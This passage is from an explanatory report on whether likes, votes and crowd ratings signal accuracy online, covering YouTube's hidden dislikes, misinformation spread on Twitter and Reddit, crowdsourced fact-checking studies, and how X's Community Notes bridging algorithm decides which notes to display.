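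The 24% figure is unreliable because the before-and-after comparison had no matched subreddits, so it can't separate the effect of hiding the button from other changes in a community. The much smaller difference between subreddits suggests that other changes may have mattered. The finding that comments did not become more hostile is a little stronger, because it agrees with the result from the discussion forum that removed downvotes altogether.

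### YouTube's hidden dislike counts

In November 2021, YouTube hid its dislike counts but kept the button. It said it wanted to protect creators from harassment, especially "dislike attacks", in which people work together to drive up a video's dislikes. In a trial earlier that year, viewers who couldn't see the count were less likely to do this. YouTube also found that attacks were proportionally more common on smaller channels. According to Google's *YouTube makes dislikes private, Facebook Subscriptions, more*, hiding the counts did not reduce viewership in the trial.

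Researchers outside the company had a brief chance to check. The counts disappeared from the site on 10 November, but for another 34 days anyone could still get them through the data service that YouTube provides for software developers. Freimane (2024), in *Gender Bias, Feedback, and Productivity*, used this period to compare trending videos by men and women in the United States and Canada. Image-recognition software inferred each creator's gender from their profile photo. The average numbers of dislikes were:

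| Measure | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes per 1,000 views | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Dislikes per 1,000 likes | 29 | 15 | 21 | 21 |

Using a difference-in-differences analysis with men as the comparison group, Freimane estimated that dislikes on women's videos fell by 21%, controlling for views and the age of the video. Women and men make different kinds of videos, so Freimane trained a model on men's videos to predict how many dislikes each woman's video would have received if a man had made it. Controlling for that prediction raised the estimate slightly, to 24%.

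The fall was largest among the most disliked videos, as one would expect if hiding the count stopped attacks. Freimane argues that the count had helped attackers coordinate by showing them that others were joining in. Muchnik and colleagues did not find this kind of negative herding, perhaps because a single fake downvote attracts sympathy, while a large and growing count encourages others to add to it.

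Women then produced 8.4% more videos relative to men, and their videos drew 15.5% more views in total. Both increases lasted for the rest of the study, which followed uploads for about a year. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of roughly 1% to 18% for videos and 0.4% to 31% for views. Results from Korea and Japan support the explanation. Women there had not received more dislikes than men, and Freimane found no change in their output or audience. Abuse did not seem to move into the comments, as their number stayed about the same and their tone did not become more negative.

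The figures compare women with men, so they don't show that YouTube as a whole gained as much. If viewers have a fixed amount of time, some of the extra views for women may have come from men's channels. The study also covers only channels that had at least one trending video, so we learn little from it about the small channels that are attacked most often.

The effect on viewers is less clear. Freimane found signs that the quality of women's videos did not fall, including slightly more positive comments. But hiding the dislike count also removed information that could have warned viewers about bad videos, such as a repair tutorial that didn't work. If the estimates are right, each video by a woman drew about 7% more views. Those extra views may have gone to good videos that attackers had previously targeted with dislikes, or to bad ones that the count would have helped viewers avoid.

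## Whether votes and ratings pick out accurate content

When YouTube hid its dislike counts, viewers lost a useful warning only if people tend to dislike inaccurate videos. Researchers can test this kind of assumption by comparing votes with outside standards such as fact-checkers' verdicts. Ordinary likes and upvotes are a very weak guide to accuracy. Ratings from small groups of laypeople can be a fairly good guide if researchers ask directly whether a story is true, though crowds have done worse with fresh news.

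### What spread on Twitter

The best-known evidence is about sharing rather than voting. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) studied Twitter rumours from 2006 to 2017 that at least one of six fact-checking organisations had investigated. They searched for replies that linked to a fact-check, then traced each rumour back to the original tweet and forward through its retweets. This gave them about 126,000 chains of retweets, involving roughly three million people.

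Twitter users were 70% more likely to retweet a falsehood than a true story, after allowing for the original poster's number of followers, activity, account age and verified status. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The people who spread falsehoods had fewer followers and tweeted less, so influential accounts don't explain the difference. False stories were more novel, meaning less like the tweets users had seen in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust.

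The reach of false stories can make people's judgement look worse than it is. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) found that true and false stories spread in chains of the same shape when the chains were the same size. False news therefore seems to have spread in much the same way as true news, except that each exposure was slightly more likely to lead to another retweet. That small difference can have a large effect on reach. If each post leads to 0.8 further retweets on average, a chain will eventually contain an average of five posts. If each leads to 0.9, the average is ten, so a 12.5% increase in the retweet rate doubles the reach.

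The comparison also leaves out most true news. Fact-checkers rarely check routine reports, such as a city council passing its budget, so the true stories in the data were ones that somebody had found doubtful. Vosoughi and colleagues got similar results with a second set of stories, which students had checked instead of the six organisations, but these were rumours too. The study is good evidence that false rumours spread more widely than true rumours on Twitter in those years, but it can't show how false stories compared with ordinary reporting.

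### Likes for good and bad news sources

Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, got around this problem by including posts whether or not anyone had checked the story. They collected almost 11 million posts with links to news sites, most of them from January 2024, on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. They judged each post by the reliability of the publisher it linked to, using ratings by fact-checkers, journalists and academics. They compared each user's posts only with other posts by the same user, so the results can't be due to some people having more followers.

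On all seven platforms, people got more likes and reshares when they linked to lower-quality sites. Across the platforms combined, posts linking to the lowest-rated sites got about 7% more likes and reshares than the same user's posts linking to the highest-rated ones. The pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, so ranking algorithms can't be the whole explanation.

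A 7% difference is tiny for an individual post. If a link to a top-rated site would get 100 likes and reshares, a link to one of the worst would get 107, and a reader could not use the count to tell them apart. In the statistical model, a difference of one standard deviation in source quality was associated with a difference of about 0.01 standard deviations in engagement. This suggests that likes contain almost no information about the reliability of the source, so it would be wrong to treat popularity as a sign that something is false.

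Conservative news also got more engagement on platforms where most of the news was conservative, and liberal news did better on liberal platforms. We would expect this if many people use a like to mean "I agree".

Mosleh and colleagues found that the gap came mostly from low engagement with well-known outlets such as *The New York Times* and Reuters, and less from unusually high engagement with unreliable ones. Perhaps links to major newspapers get fewer likes because followers have already seen the stories. Likes would then measure novelty, as retweets may have on Twitter. A publisher's rating is also only a rough measure of a story's accuracy, because unreliable sites publish some true stories and good newspapers make mistakes.

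### Scores on Reddit

Data from Reddit seem at first to show the opposite. In *Engagement with fact-checked posts on Reddit*, Bond and Garrett (2023) used a method like that of the Twitter study. They searched comments from 2016 to 2018 for links to three fact-checkers (PolitiFact, Snopes and *The Washington Post*) and classified the post above each comment by the fact-checker's verdict. Posts judged true had an average score of 3,510, compared with 1,770 for posts judged false.

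But Bond and Garrett also found about 18,000 threads that linked to the same news stories and had no fact-check in the comments. In those threads, truth made little difference to how much people discussed a post:

| Average per post | True, with fact-check | False, with fact-check | True, no fact-check | False, no fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 930 | 582 | 61 | 87 |
| Different commenters | 286 | 153 | 22 | 22 |
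| Longest chain of replies | 11.6 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Hours between first and last comment | 323 | 235 | 70 | 70 |

If Reddit users could recognise false stories unaided, the two right-hand columns should differ more than they do. Users may have responded to the fact-check instead. Discussion of false posts sped up until someone linked to a fact-check, then died down faster than discussion of true ones. If so, votes can reflect accuracy, but only those cast after somebody has checked the story. For false posts, half of the first fact-checks took more than 64 minutes to appear. By then a post may have collected many upvotes, and probably few of those voters come back to change them.

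The high scores could also have come before the fact-checks, since busy threads have more people who might post one. Bond and Garrett could not check the order because Reddit does not release the times of votes.

The averages also pool posts from many communities, which could create a gap between true and false posts even if voters ignored accuracy. Suppose a large subreddit has 70 true posts and 30 false ones, all with a score of 5,000, and a small subreddit has 30 true posts and 70 false ones, all with a score of 500. True and false posts score the same within each subreddit, but across both, the true posts average 3,650 and the false ones 1,850, which is close to the gap that Bond and Garrett found. The subreddits in the study did differ in their share of false stories. In r/conspiracy, for example, 62% of the threads linked to stories classified as false.

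The labels also contain some error, because a fact-check in the comments might concern something the poster or another user wrote rather than the linked article. Bond and Garrett treat the two platforms' different results as a warning against generalising from Twitter, and they mention Reddit's threaded discussions, its moderators and its younger, more liberal users as possible reasons for the difference. Their data can't show which of these mattered.

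### What voters reward instead

If upvotes don't follow accuracy, they may follow a post's wording. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2025) used 11 million posts from 100 subreddits to estimate how each feature of a post's language affected its odds of a high score. They allowed for the author's reputation and activity, the time of posting and the community.

Posts that invited a broad discussion had about 43% higher odds of a high score than narrow requests for help. Each standard deviation of readability raised the odds by about 40%. Posts full of questions had about 30% lower odds, while toxic language lowered the odds by only about 5%. If 10% of posts normally get a high score, a 43% increase in the odds raises that share to about 14%, and a 5% decrease lowers it to 9.5%.

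Readability and a good topic for discussion are virtues, but a false post can have both. Tentative language also lowered scores, which is more worrying for accuracy. Someone who writes "this probably works, but I've only tested it on the old version" may score lower than someone who gives the same advice with no warning. If posters learn from this, they will drop caveats that readers need.

That conclusion depends on the researchers' assumption that, after their adjustments, nothing unmeasured influenced both a post's wording and its score. But people often hedge because they don't know much about a subject, and voters may mark down their posts for being uninformative rather than for the hedging. An experiment could separate the two effects by posting the same advice with and without the hedge.

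Negative votes may be even harder to interpret than positive ones. Yu and colleagues found that "not helpful" votes on a restaurant site had little to do with most features of a review. The main exception was the star rating, with very high and very low ratings drawing the most such votes. A reader who loved a restaurant may vote against a one-star review even if it describes the meal well. The people who cast these votes also wrote fewer and shorter reviews themselves.

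Yu and colleagues suggest that readers faced with hundreds of reviews save effort by marking the good ones and ignoring the rest. A bad review would then usually get no vote, leaving the "not helpful" button to people with a grievance. They also cite a laboratory experiment in which participants instead said they found reviews unhelpful for reasons such as missing information, poor writing and low credibility. People may well have those standards when a researcher asks for their reasons, but apply them only occasionally when choosing somewhere to eat.

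### Good posts that nobody votes on

A low score can also mean that hardly anyone saw the post. Gilbert (2013), in *Widespread Underprovision on Reddit*, found that users overlooked 52% of the site's most popular links the first time someone submitted them. Since these links later did very well, there was probably little wrong with them. Gilbert argues that too few people vote on new posts because doing so is a chore that benefits everybody else, and most people would rather read the front page.

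Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity Dynamics and Intrinsic Quality in Reddit and Hacker News*, reached the more favourable conclusion that popularity reflected quality fairly strongly on Reddit and on Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers. Stoddard defined an article's quality as the relative number of votes it would get if the site showed every article to the same number of people without bias, and estimated this from how votes arrived over time.

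The two findings are compatible, because readers can overlook one submission of a link and notice a later one. If each submission of a good link had a 48% chance of being noticed, a link submitted three separate times would have an 86% chance of being noticed at least once. Readers would eventually see most good links, although the first person to submit one would often get no credit. A comment or essay that is posted only once doesn't get a second chance. Gilbert's figure leaves out links that never became popular, so nobody knows how many good ones readers never noticed.

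Neither study measured accuracy. Stoddard defines quality as what voters would choose under fair conditions, so a funny but false article could score highly. Overlooked posts are still a problem for accuracy, because corrections tend to come late. A careful rebuttal posted after most voters have left may get a score of 1, and a later reader could mistake that for the voters' judgment of it.

### Asking people what is true

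A voter on a forum chooses what to judge and what the vote means. Researchers can remove both choices by asking people whether a particular item is accurate. In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) asked Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites, including mainstream outlets, highly partisan sites and sites known for fabricated stories. When the researchers gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight, the average ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

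This is a much better result than any for likes or upvotes, but it may be partly because people overwhelmingly distrust publishers they have never heard of. That distrust makes ratings more accurate when most of the unfamiliar publishers make up stories, but less accurate for small or new outlets that report honestly. A rating for a whole publisher also can't separate its true stories from its false ones.

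In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) asked 1,128 Americans, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, to rate the accuracy of articles on seven related scales. Each person read the headlines and opening lines of 20 articles, and half could also see who had published each one. Facebook supplied articles that were widely shared, dealt with health or civic topics, or that its software had flagged as suspicious. The researchers used 207 that made a factual claim in the headline or opening lines. Three professional fact-checkers researched all 207 articles independently.

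The professional fact-checkers often disagreed. All three put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49% of the time, and the average correlation between any two of them was 0.62, which Allen and colleagues used as the benchmark for laypeople. When laypeople could see the publisher, the average rating of eight of them, half from each party, had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average rating, which was not significantly below the benchmark. With 22 laypeople, the correlation was 0.66, which was significantly above it.

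It doesn't follow that 22 laypeople are better than a fact-checker. The crowd's ratings were compared with an average of three professionals, which contains less random error than the rating of one. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two fact-checkers, a fourth of the same standard should have this correlation with the average of the other three:

$$
r = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{(1 + 2\rho)/3}} = \frac{0.62}{\sqrt{2.24/3}} \approx 0.72
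$$

The crowd's 0.66 falls a little short of that stricter standard. Against a typical individual fact-checker instead, the crowd's correlation would be about 0.57, compared with 0.62 between two fact-checkers. That is still impressive for people who spent an average of 36 seconds on each article and did no research.

Allen and colleagues also measured how well the crowd could separate true articles from the rest. Given one article that most fact-checkers had called true and one that most had not, a group of 26 laypeople who could see the publisher rated the true one higher 86% of the time. A system that used these ratings to label each article as true or not true would be right about 83% of the time when the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74% of the time when they weren't.

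Individual laypeople were often wrong, but the group did well because many of their errors cancelled out, as the jury theorem would suggest. Political bias can cancel out too, but only if both sides are present in equal numbers. For example, suppose an article deserves a 3 on a seven-point scale, but members of one party rate it 1 point too high and members of the other rate it 1 point too low. The average rating will be 3 in a balanced group, but 3.6 if four-fifths of the group belong to the first party.

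Users choose whether to vote on a live platform, so nothing ensures equal numbers from each political side. Organised groups can also choose which items to vote on. Allen and colleagues recommend that a platform invite random users to rate particular items, as a pollster would, because attackers could then sway a rating only if many of them were invited. They estimate that ten ratings of an article cost about $0.90 at the rate they paid. They also warn that it was easy to balance the raters because the two American parties are about the same size. In a country where one ethnic group far outnumbers another, a false claim about the smaller group might be rated accurate on average.

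### Why crowds did worse on fresh stories

Another test from the same year was much less encouraging. Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, had ordinary people and professional fact-checkers evaluate popular news stories within three days of publication. No simple way of combining the ordinary people's answers came close to the professionals' performance, according to *Can ordinary users effectively fact check fake news in real time*, a summary by CSMaP, the New York University centre that ran the study. Machine-learning models that used the same answers usually did better than the simple methods but still fell short of the professionals.

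The age of the stories is probably part of the reason. In the study by Allen and colleagues, the fact-checkers began in October 2019 and the laypeople rated the articles in February 2020, so most of the articles were probably at least three months old by then. A false story may have been debunked in that time, and some people would remember. On the day a story is published, laypeople have only the article and their sense of what is plausible, while professionals know how to find the original document or call the person quoted.

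Two of the researchers behind the less encouraging study discuss the two approaches to testing crowds in *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021). The essay begins with a contest to guess the weight of an ox at a country fair, described by the statistician Francis Galton. Nobody guessed the exact weight, but the average guess was only one pound out. People at the fair could look at the ox, so each guess was based on some evidence. Most readers of a new hoax may have seen nothing except the hoax, and averaging their opinions can't supply the missing facts.

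The two studies also set different standards for success. Allen and colleagues asked whether a crowd agrees with fact-checkers about as well as fact-checkers agree with each other. Godel and colleagues asked whether a crowd can identify false stories as reliably as a professional. A crowd that labels 74% to 83% of articles correctly could meet the first standard but not the second. How the studies combined answers may also have mattered. The simple rules that did poorly included taking the most common answer, which ignores how doubtful people were. Allen and colleagues averaged ratings on a scale and chose the cut-off that worked best.

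Raters' political knowledge made some difference. In the study of fresh stories, crowds did best when the researchers used only people with high political knowledge. Allen and colleagues found that such people agreed more with fact-checkers, but that a group of 26 did not do significantly better when it included only them. Selecting them mainly reduced the number of raters needed, by about half. The participants in that study were unusually well educated, with two-thirds holding a bachelor's degree, so there may have been less to gain from being selective.

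The share of stories that are false affects how often a crowd's flags are correct, even if the crowd's judgement never changes. Suppose a crowd flags 80% of false stories and mistakenly flags 15% of true ones. If half of the stories are false, 84% of its flags will be correct. If only 5% are false, as might be the case on a site full of ordinary news, 22% will be. The first study used articles that Facebook's software had already picked out as suspicious, so its results apply best to platforms that screen articles in the same way.

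Other research mostly supports the optimistic side. A review whose abstract appears in beSpacific's *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* concludes that crowd ratings correlate strongly with fact-checkers' ratings across studies with different designs, articles and participants. A strong correlation is enough for some purposes only. A platform could reasonably use crowd ratings to decide which stories fact-checkers should look at first, or to show doubtful stories a little less often. Allen and colleagues prefer such gradual adjustments to "true" and "false" labels, because a sharp cut-off turns small rating errors into large ones. The evidence doesn't support letting a crowd decide alone in the first hours after a story breaks.

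### Buttons for trust and agreement

Surveys pay people to answer a careful question, but a platform would need to get a similar answer from a single unpaid click. Globig, Holtz and Sharot (2023) tested whether "trust" and "distrust" buttons could provide one in *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms to halt the spread of misinformation*. Participants in their simulated social networks saw a mixture of true and false posts, and their use of the trust buttons separated true posts from false ones better than their use of "like" and "dislike" did.

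The new buttons improved what people shared as well as how they voted, which is rare. Participants who expected their posts to receive trust and distrust votes shared more true posts relative to false ones than participants who expected likes and dislikes. When the researchers fitted a model of how people weigh evidence before making a choice, the results suggested that these participants gave more weight to signs of whether a post was true.

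The result may not fully carry over to a real network, because the participants had no friends to support and no political campaign to win. If a platform announced that distrusted posts would reach fewer people, some users would press "distrust" on anything they wanted to suppress, and the button might slowly become another dislike button. Breaking news would also remain a problem, since people can't report knowledge they don't have.

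LessWrong has separate votes for quality and agreement, so readers can disagree with a comment without lowering its quality score. Suppose 100 people vote on a well-argued comment, and 60 of them disagree with it. With a single vote, if everyone votes by agreement, the comment scores −20. With separate votes, if the 40 who agree and 45 of the 60 who disagree upvote its quality, and the other 15 downvote it, the comment scores 70 for quality and −20 for agreement. Readers can then find the comment and also see that most voters disagreed with it.

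Having people vote on quality and agreement separately works only if they treat them as different questions. If they rate whatever they agree with as high quality, the second score adds nothing. The arrangement has had little formal testing. Researchers could test it fairly simply by taking comments that made predictions and checking whether the agreement score was a better guide than the quality score to which ones came true. Even honest agreement votes measure only what the members of one forum believe.

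Changing the button therefore doesn't address who presses it. X's Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections to posts, deals with this by publishing a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, as Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) explain in *Two Fault Lines*.

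## Community Notes: requiring agreement between raters who usually disagree

Community Notes is the largest attempt so far to turn users' ratings into a signal of accuracy. It requires agreement between raters who usually disagree, an approach known as bridging, which is meant to stop the larger camp from outvoting the smaller one regardless of the facts. The notes that X displays seem to be mostly accurate, and they slow the spread of the posts they correct. But only about one note in ten is ever displayed, typically many hours after the post.

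### From a proposed note to a displayed one

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Contributors must have been active on X for at least six months and have a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). A contributor who thinks a post is misleading can write a note of up to 280 characters, usually with a link to a source. Other contributors then rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". Ordinary users can't see the note at this stage.

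An algorithm uses these ratings to give the note a status. Miller, Baxter and colleagues describe the process from inside the company in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). Helpful notes appear beneath the post for everyone. Notes that raters reject stay hidden, as do notes without a clear verdict, which keep the status "needs more ratings". In practice, a note needs at least ten ratings to appear and at least five to be rejected. X recalculates the status as ratings arrive, so a displayed note can disappear. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) explains that X stops recalculating once a note is 14 days old.

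In the pilot's first year, a simple majority of ratings decided a note's status. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) report in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* that X replaced that rule with bridging in March 2022.

### How the algorithm finds agreement

X doesn't ask contributors about their politics. The algorithm works out who disagrees with whom from their ratings alone, by fitting one equation to all of them:

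$$
\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n
$$

Here *r̂<sub>un</sub>* is the rating that the model predicts rater *u* will give note *n*, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful. The overall mean, *μ*, reflects how favourable ratings are in general. The rater intercept, *i<sub>u</sub>*, measures how generous a rater is, and the note intercept, *i<sub>n</sub>*, measures how helpful people find the note regardless of their viewpoint. The rater factor, *f<sub>u</sub>*, and the note factor, *f<sub>n</sub>*, are positions on a single line. Their product raises the predicted rating if the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. In practice, the line corresponds closely to left and right in politics.

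Whether a note is displayed depends mainly on its intercept. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) gives the threshold for display as 0.4, and notes with an intercept below −0.05 count as not helpful. Andreou and Sirivianos list further checks in the current system, including a limit on how far a displayed note can lean to one side and extra models for particular topics and groups.

Suppose that 80 raters have a factor of 1 and 20 have a factor of −1, and leave out the overall mean and the rater intercepts. All of the 80 find note A helpful, but none of the 20 do. Note B gets approval from 70% of each side. The model then has to satisfy these equations:

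$$
\text{A: } i_n + f_n = 1,\quad i_n - f_n = 0 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } i_n + f_n = 0.7,\quad i_n - f_n = 0.7
$$

| | Approval among the 80 | Approval among the 20 | Overall approval | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.7 |

A plain count prefers A, and bridging prefers B. The intercept in this example is just the average of the two sides' approval rates, so each side counts equally and a rater in the smaller group has four times as much influence as one in the larger group. (X's threshold of 0.4 applies to intercepts measured relative to the overall mean, so it can't be compared directly with these figures.)

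If all 80 approve of a note and nobody on the other side has voted, any intercept and factor that add up to 1 fit the ratings equally well. The algorithm penalises large values and chooses the split with the smallest total penalty. The penalty is five times heavier for intercepts than for factors (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026, *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*), so here the intercept is 1/6 and the factor is 5/6. The model therefore attributes most of the approval to shared politics until the other side votes. If the 20 then approve too, the intercept rises to about 1.

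Bridging protects against one camp's mistakes, but not against mistakes that both camps share. The rule can also hold back an accurate note that one camp rejects, because its ratings would resemble note A's. The absence of a note is therefore weak evidence that a post is true.

### Whether displayed notes are accurate

The most direct check of accuracy covers notes on COVID-19 vaccines. Matthew Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the notes they examined were entirely accurate, according to Miller and colleagues. This is impressive for such a divisive subject, but contributors can also easily find official data and published research on it to cite.

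In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) provide a rougher check across many subjects. They collected 47,899 replies from January and February 2026 in which X users asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether a post was true. Grok rated 19,042 of the posts that met the researchers' criteria as true or false. Notes appeared beneath 7.0% of the posts it rated false and 1.6% of those it rated true. About four in five of these notes were on posts it rated false. More than a third of the notes on posts it rated true dealt with context or a side issue and didn't dispute the post's main claim.

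Grok is an imperfect standard. In a test that Wack and Warren cite, an earlier version agreed with a professional fact-checker 58% of the time, but the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59% of the time. Even allowing for Grok's errors, the pattern suggests that displayed notes are usually right but rare. In the same data, 93% of the posts that Grok judged false had no displayed note.

Raters also seem to respond to evidence, which ordinary voters often don't. Solovev and Pröllochs (2025), in *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, analysed 41,128 notes and 2.8 million ratings. About 89% of the notes contained a link, most often to a media outlet or a public authority. The odds of a helpful rating were 2.7 times higher for notes with a link, although Andreou and Sirivianos cite 2.33 from the same research. If half of the ratings on notes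 without links were favourable, that would mean 70% to 73% were favourable on notes with links. Raters rated notes lower if they linked to highly biased sources, whether left-wing or right-wing.

Part of this difference may come from the writers, since someone who bothers to find a source probably writes a better note in other ways too. A link also doesn't prove that the note describes its source correctly. But raters who prefer notes with sources, and neutral sources over partisan ones, are at least rewarding something related to accuracy.

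### What a note does to the post

In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) used a difference-in-differences design to measure how displayed notes affect reposts. They started with 237,677 posts on which contributors had proposed notes, matched each post that had a displayed note with a similar post that had none, and compared how reposts changed after the note appeared. Over roughly the next 12 hours, the note reduced reposts by 62%. The effect grew from 39% in the first hour to 68% in the twelfth. Displayed notes also doubled the odds that authors would delete their posts.

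Slaughter, Peytavin, Ugander and Saveski (2025) found a smaller effect in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They compared each post that had a note with a synthetic control, an artificial post built by combining data from posts without notes. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) report in *The Laziness of the Crowd* that the study found reductions of 46% in reposts and 44% in likes over 48 hours. Notes that appeared within 12 hours of the post cut reposts by about half, while those that took more than 47 hours had little effect.

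Neither study assigned notes at random. If a newspaper debunks a story, raters may approve a note more readily just as other users stop sharing the post, and the comparison would then overstate the note's effect. In the 2024 study, though, reposts of the matched posts followed similar trends before the notes appeared, and the gap opened within an hour of display, so coincidental news coverage is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

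The larger limitation is that these percentages apply only to what happens after the note appears. In the 2024 study, the median displayed note appeared 18.1 hours after the post. Posts with displayed notes took an average of 6.25 hours to receive half the reposts they would get in their first 36 hours. If the number of reposts still to come halved every 6.25 hours, 87% of reposts would have happened before a typical note appeared. Cutting the remaining 13% by 62% would reduce the total by only about 8%.

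This helps to explain why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no evidence that introducing the scheme significantly reduced reposts and likes of misleading posts overall. A note can strongly affect the people who see it without much reducing the total reach of a false story.

Delays can be worse in an emergency. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* examined popular false claims about two hurricanes that hit the United States in 2024. Only 10% of the sampled claims received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours. X could lower its threshold to display notes sooner, but crowds judge fresh news poorly, so this might let through more mistaken notes.

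### Why most notes never appear

By July 2024, X had displayed 10.0% of the 437,396 notes that Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs studied. The share was 10.85% in the June 2026 data that Andreou and Sirivianos used, which left out notes with very few ratings. Some notes should stay hidden because they are wrong, argue with an opinion or correct an obvious joke, but the system also holds back good notes. Wack and colleagues cite an analysis by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election never appeared. They also cite simulations by Truong and colleagues in which the algorithm hid more than 40% of the helpful notes, though that figure depends on assumptions about how partisan raters are.

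The chance that a note will appear varies widely by subject. Andreou and Sirivianos sorted some of the notes by keyword and measured their average distance from the political centre:

| Subject of the note | Share displayed | Average distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% | 0.27 |
| AI and technology | 21.7% | 0.28 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% | 0.31 |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 9.0% | 0.44 |
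| Elections | 7.4% | 0.50 |
| Immigration | 6.7% | 0.53 |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% | 0.40 |

Both sides can agree that a cryptocurrency giveaway is a fraud, so a note about it passes easily. Raters disagree much more about notes on immigration and elections, and those may be the subjects on which people most need a correction that both sides accept.

Many notes fail because too few people rate them. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes without a verdict in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings. This puts small language communities at a disadvantage. Notes in Greek had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. X displayed 7.8% of the Greek notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the share of Greek notes displayed rose to 11.7%, slightly above the overall share.

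Raters may also avoid notes on claims that are hard to check. Wack and colleagues asked 382 survey participants how plausible the claims in about 2,250 vaccine-related posts were and how hard they would be to fact-check. The harder a claim seemed to check, the less likely it was to receive a displayed note. The researchers attribute this to volunteers preferring to rate notes on obvious falsehoods, which take little effort to assess.

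A claim may also be hard to check because the evidence is mixed, in which case raters are right to hesitate. Wack and colleagues used AI fact-checking to help rule out explanations of this kind, but they inferred the raters' reluctance rather than observing it directly. If they are right, the scheme works worst on plausible falsehoods, which are the most likely to fool people. Abstaining can make votes more informative, but on Community Notes it can also leave a correct note without enough ratings to appear.

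### Notes that disappear

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs followed 43,782 displayed notes and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status. Notes on posts about health or politics, and on posts by influential accounts, were more likely to disappear.

Displaying a note seems to affect its later ratings, much as a visible score affects later votes, perhaps because raters care more about the status of a note that is being shown. The researchers found that once a note became visible, the number of ratings rose sharply. Raters who usually agreed with the note's writer became more favourable, and those who usually disagreed became more hostile. The researchers' simulations suggest that the hostile ratings caused a substantial part of the cases in which notes lost their status. Some notes may have lost it for a good reason, since early raters can miss a mistake and a verdict based on 200 ratings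 should be more reliable than one based on ten.

Organised groups can exploit this. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a note that lost its helpful status about a day after the account it corrected asked a large following on another platform to rate the note unhelpful. One case can't show that the campaign worked, since about three in ten displayed notes disappear anyway. Researchers at the Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, a coordinated group of between 5% and 20% of raters could keep helpful notes on a chosen type of content from appearing.

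Requiring agreement between both sides is probably better at keeping false notes from being displayed than at keeping accurate ones from being hidden. A group would need approval from both sides to get a false note displayed, but it may be able to hide an accurate one by turning just one side against it.

Contributors' incentives may also weaken the system. According to *Auditing the Auditors*, contributors who rate a note helpful may receive negative feedback if its final status is "not helpful". Raters who want a good record therefore have a reason to guess what others will decide. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an argument by Alimohammadi and colleagues that consensus systems push minority raters towards the majority view. That would be particularly harmful in Community Notes, because agreement between opposing camps is evidence of quality only if each camp judges for itself.

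### Disagreement that isn't between left and right

The algorithm places everyone on one line, but people can share a political position and still disagree about, for example, whether to trust a public health agency. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line is enough by fitting the model to millions of ratings and predicting others they had held back. The typical prediction error was 0.377 with no lines and 0.309 with one. Adding a second line clearly improved the predictions, lowering the error to 0.290, but a third lowered it only to 0.289.

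The researchers interpret the second line as trust in institutions, since notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine lie furthest along it. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X had displayed 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

Suppose that half of the raters on each political side trust health agencies and half don't. A note that cites a health agency gets approval from 90% of the raters who trust these agencies and 20% of those who don't. Approval is then 55% on both sides. A model that places raters only on a left-right line can't distinguish this note from one that everybody finds mediocre.

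Adding a second line to the model would reveal the split, but the note would still have a low intercept and stay hidden under the present rule. X could require agreement across both divides, which would be stricter than the current rule, or across either one, which would be more lenient. Andreou and Sirivianos leave that choice open. Somebody has to decide which disagreements a note must bridge, because ratings alone can't settle that.

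### True posts that people doubt

People can also wrongly reject something true. In the study by Wack and Warren, Grok judged 51.4% of the posts to be true, counting only those on which it gave a verdict of true or false. People who doubted a post enough to ask about it were therefore about as likely to be doubting a true post as a false one.

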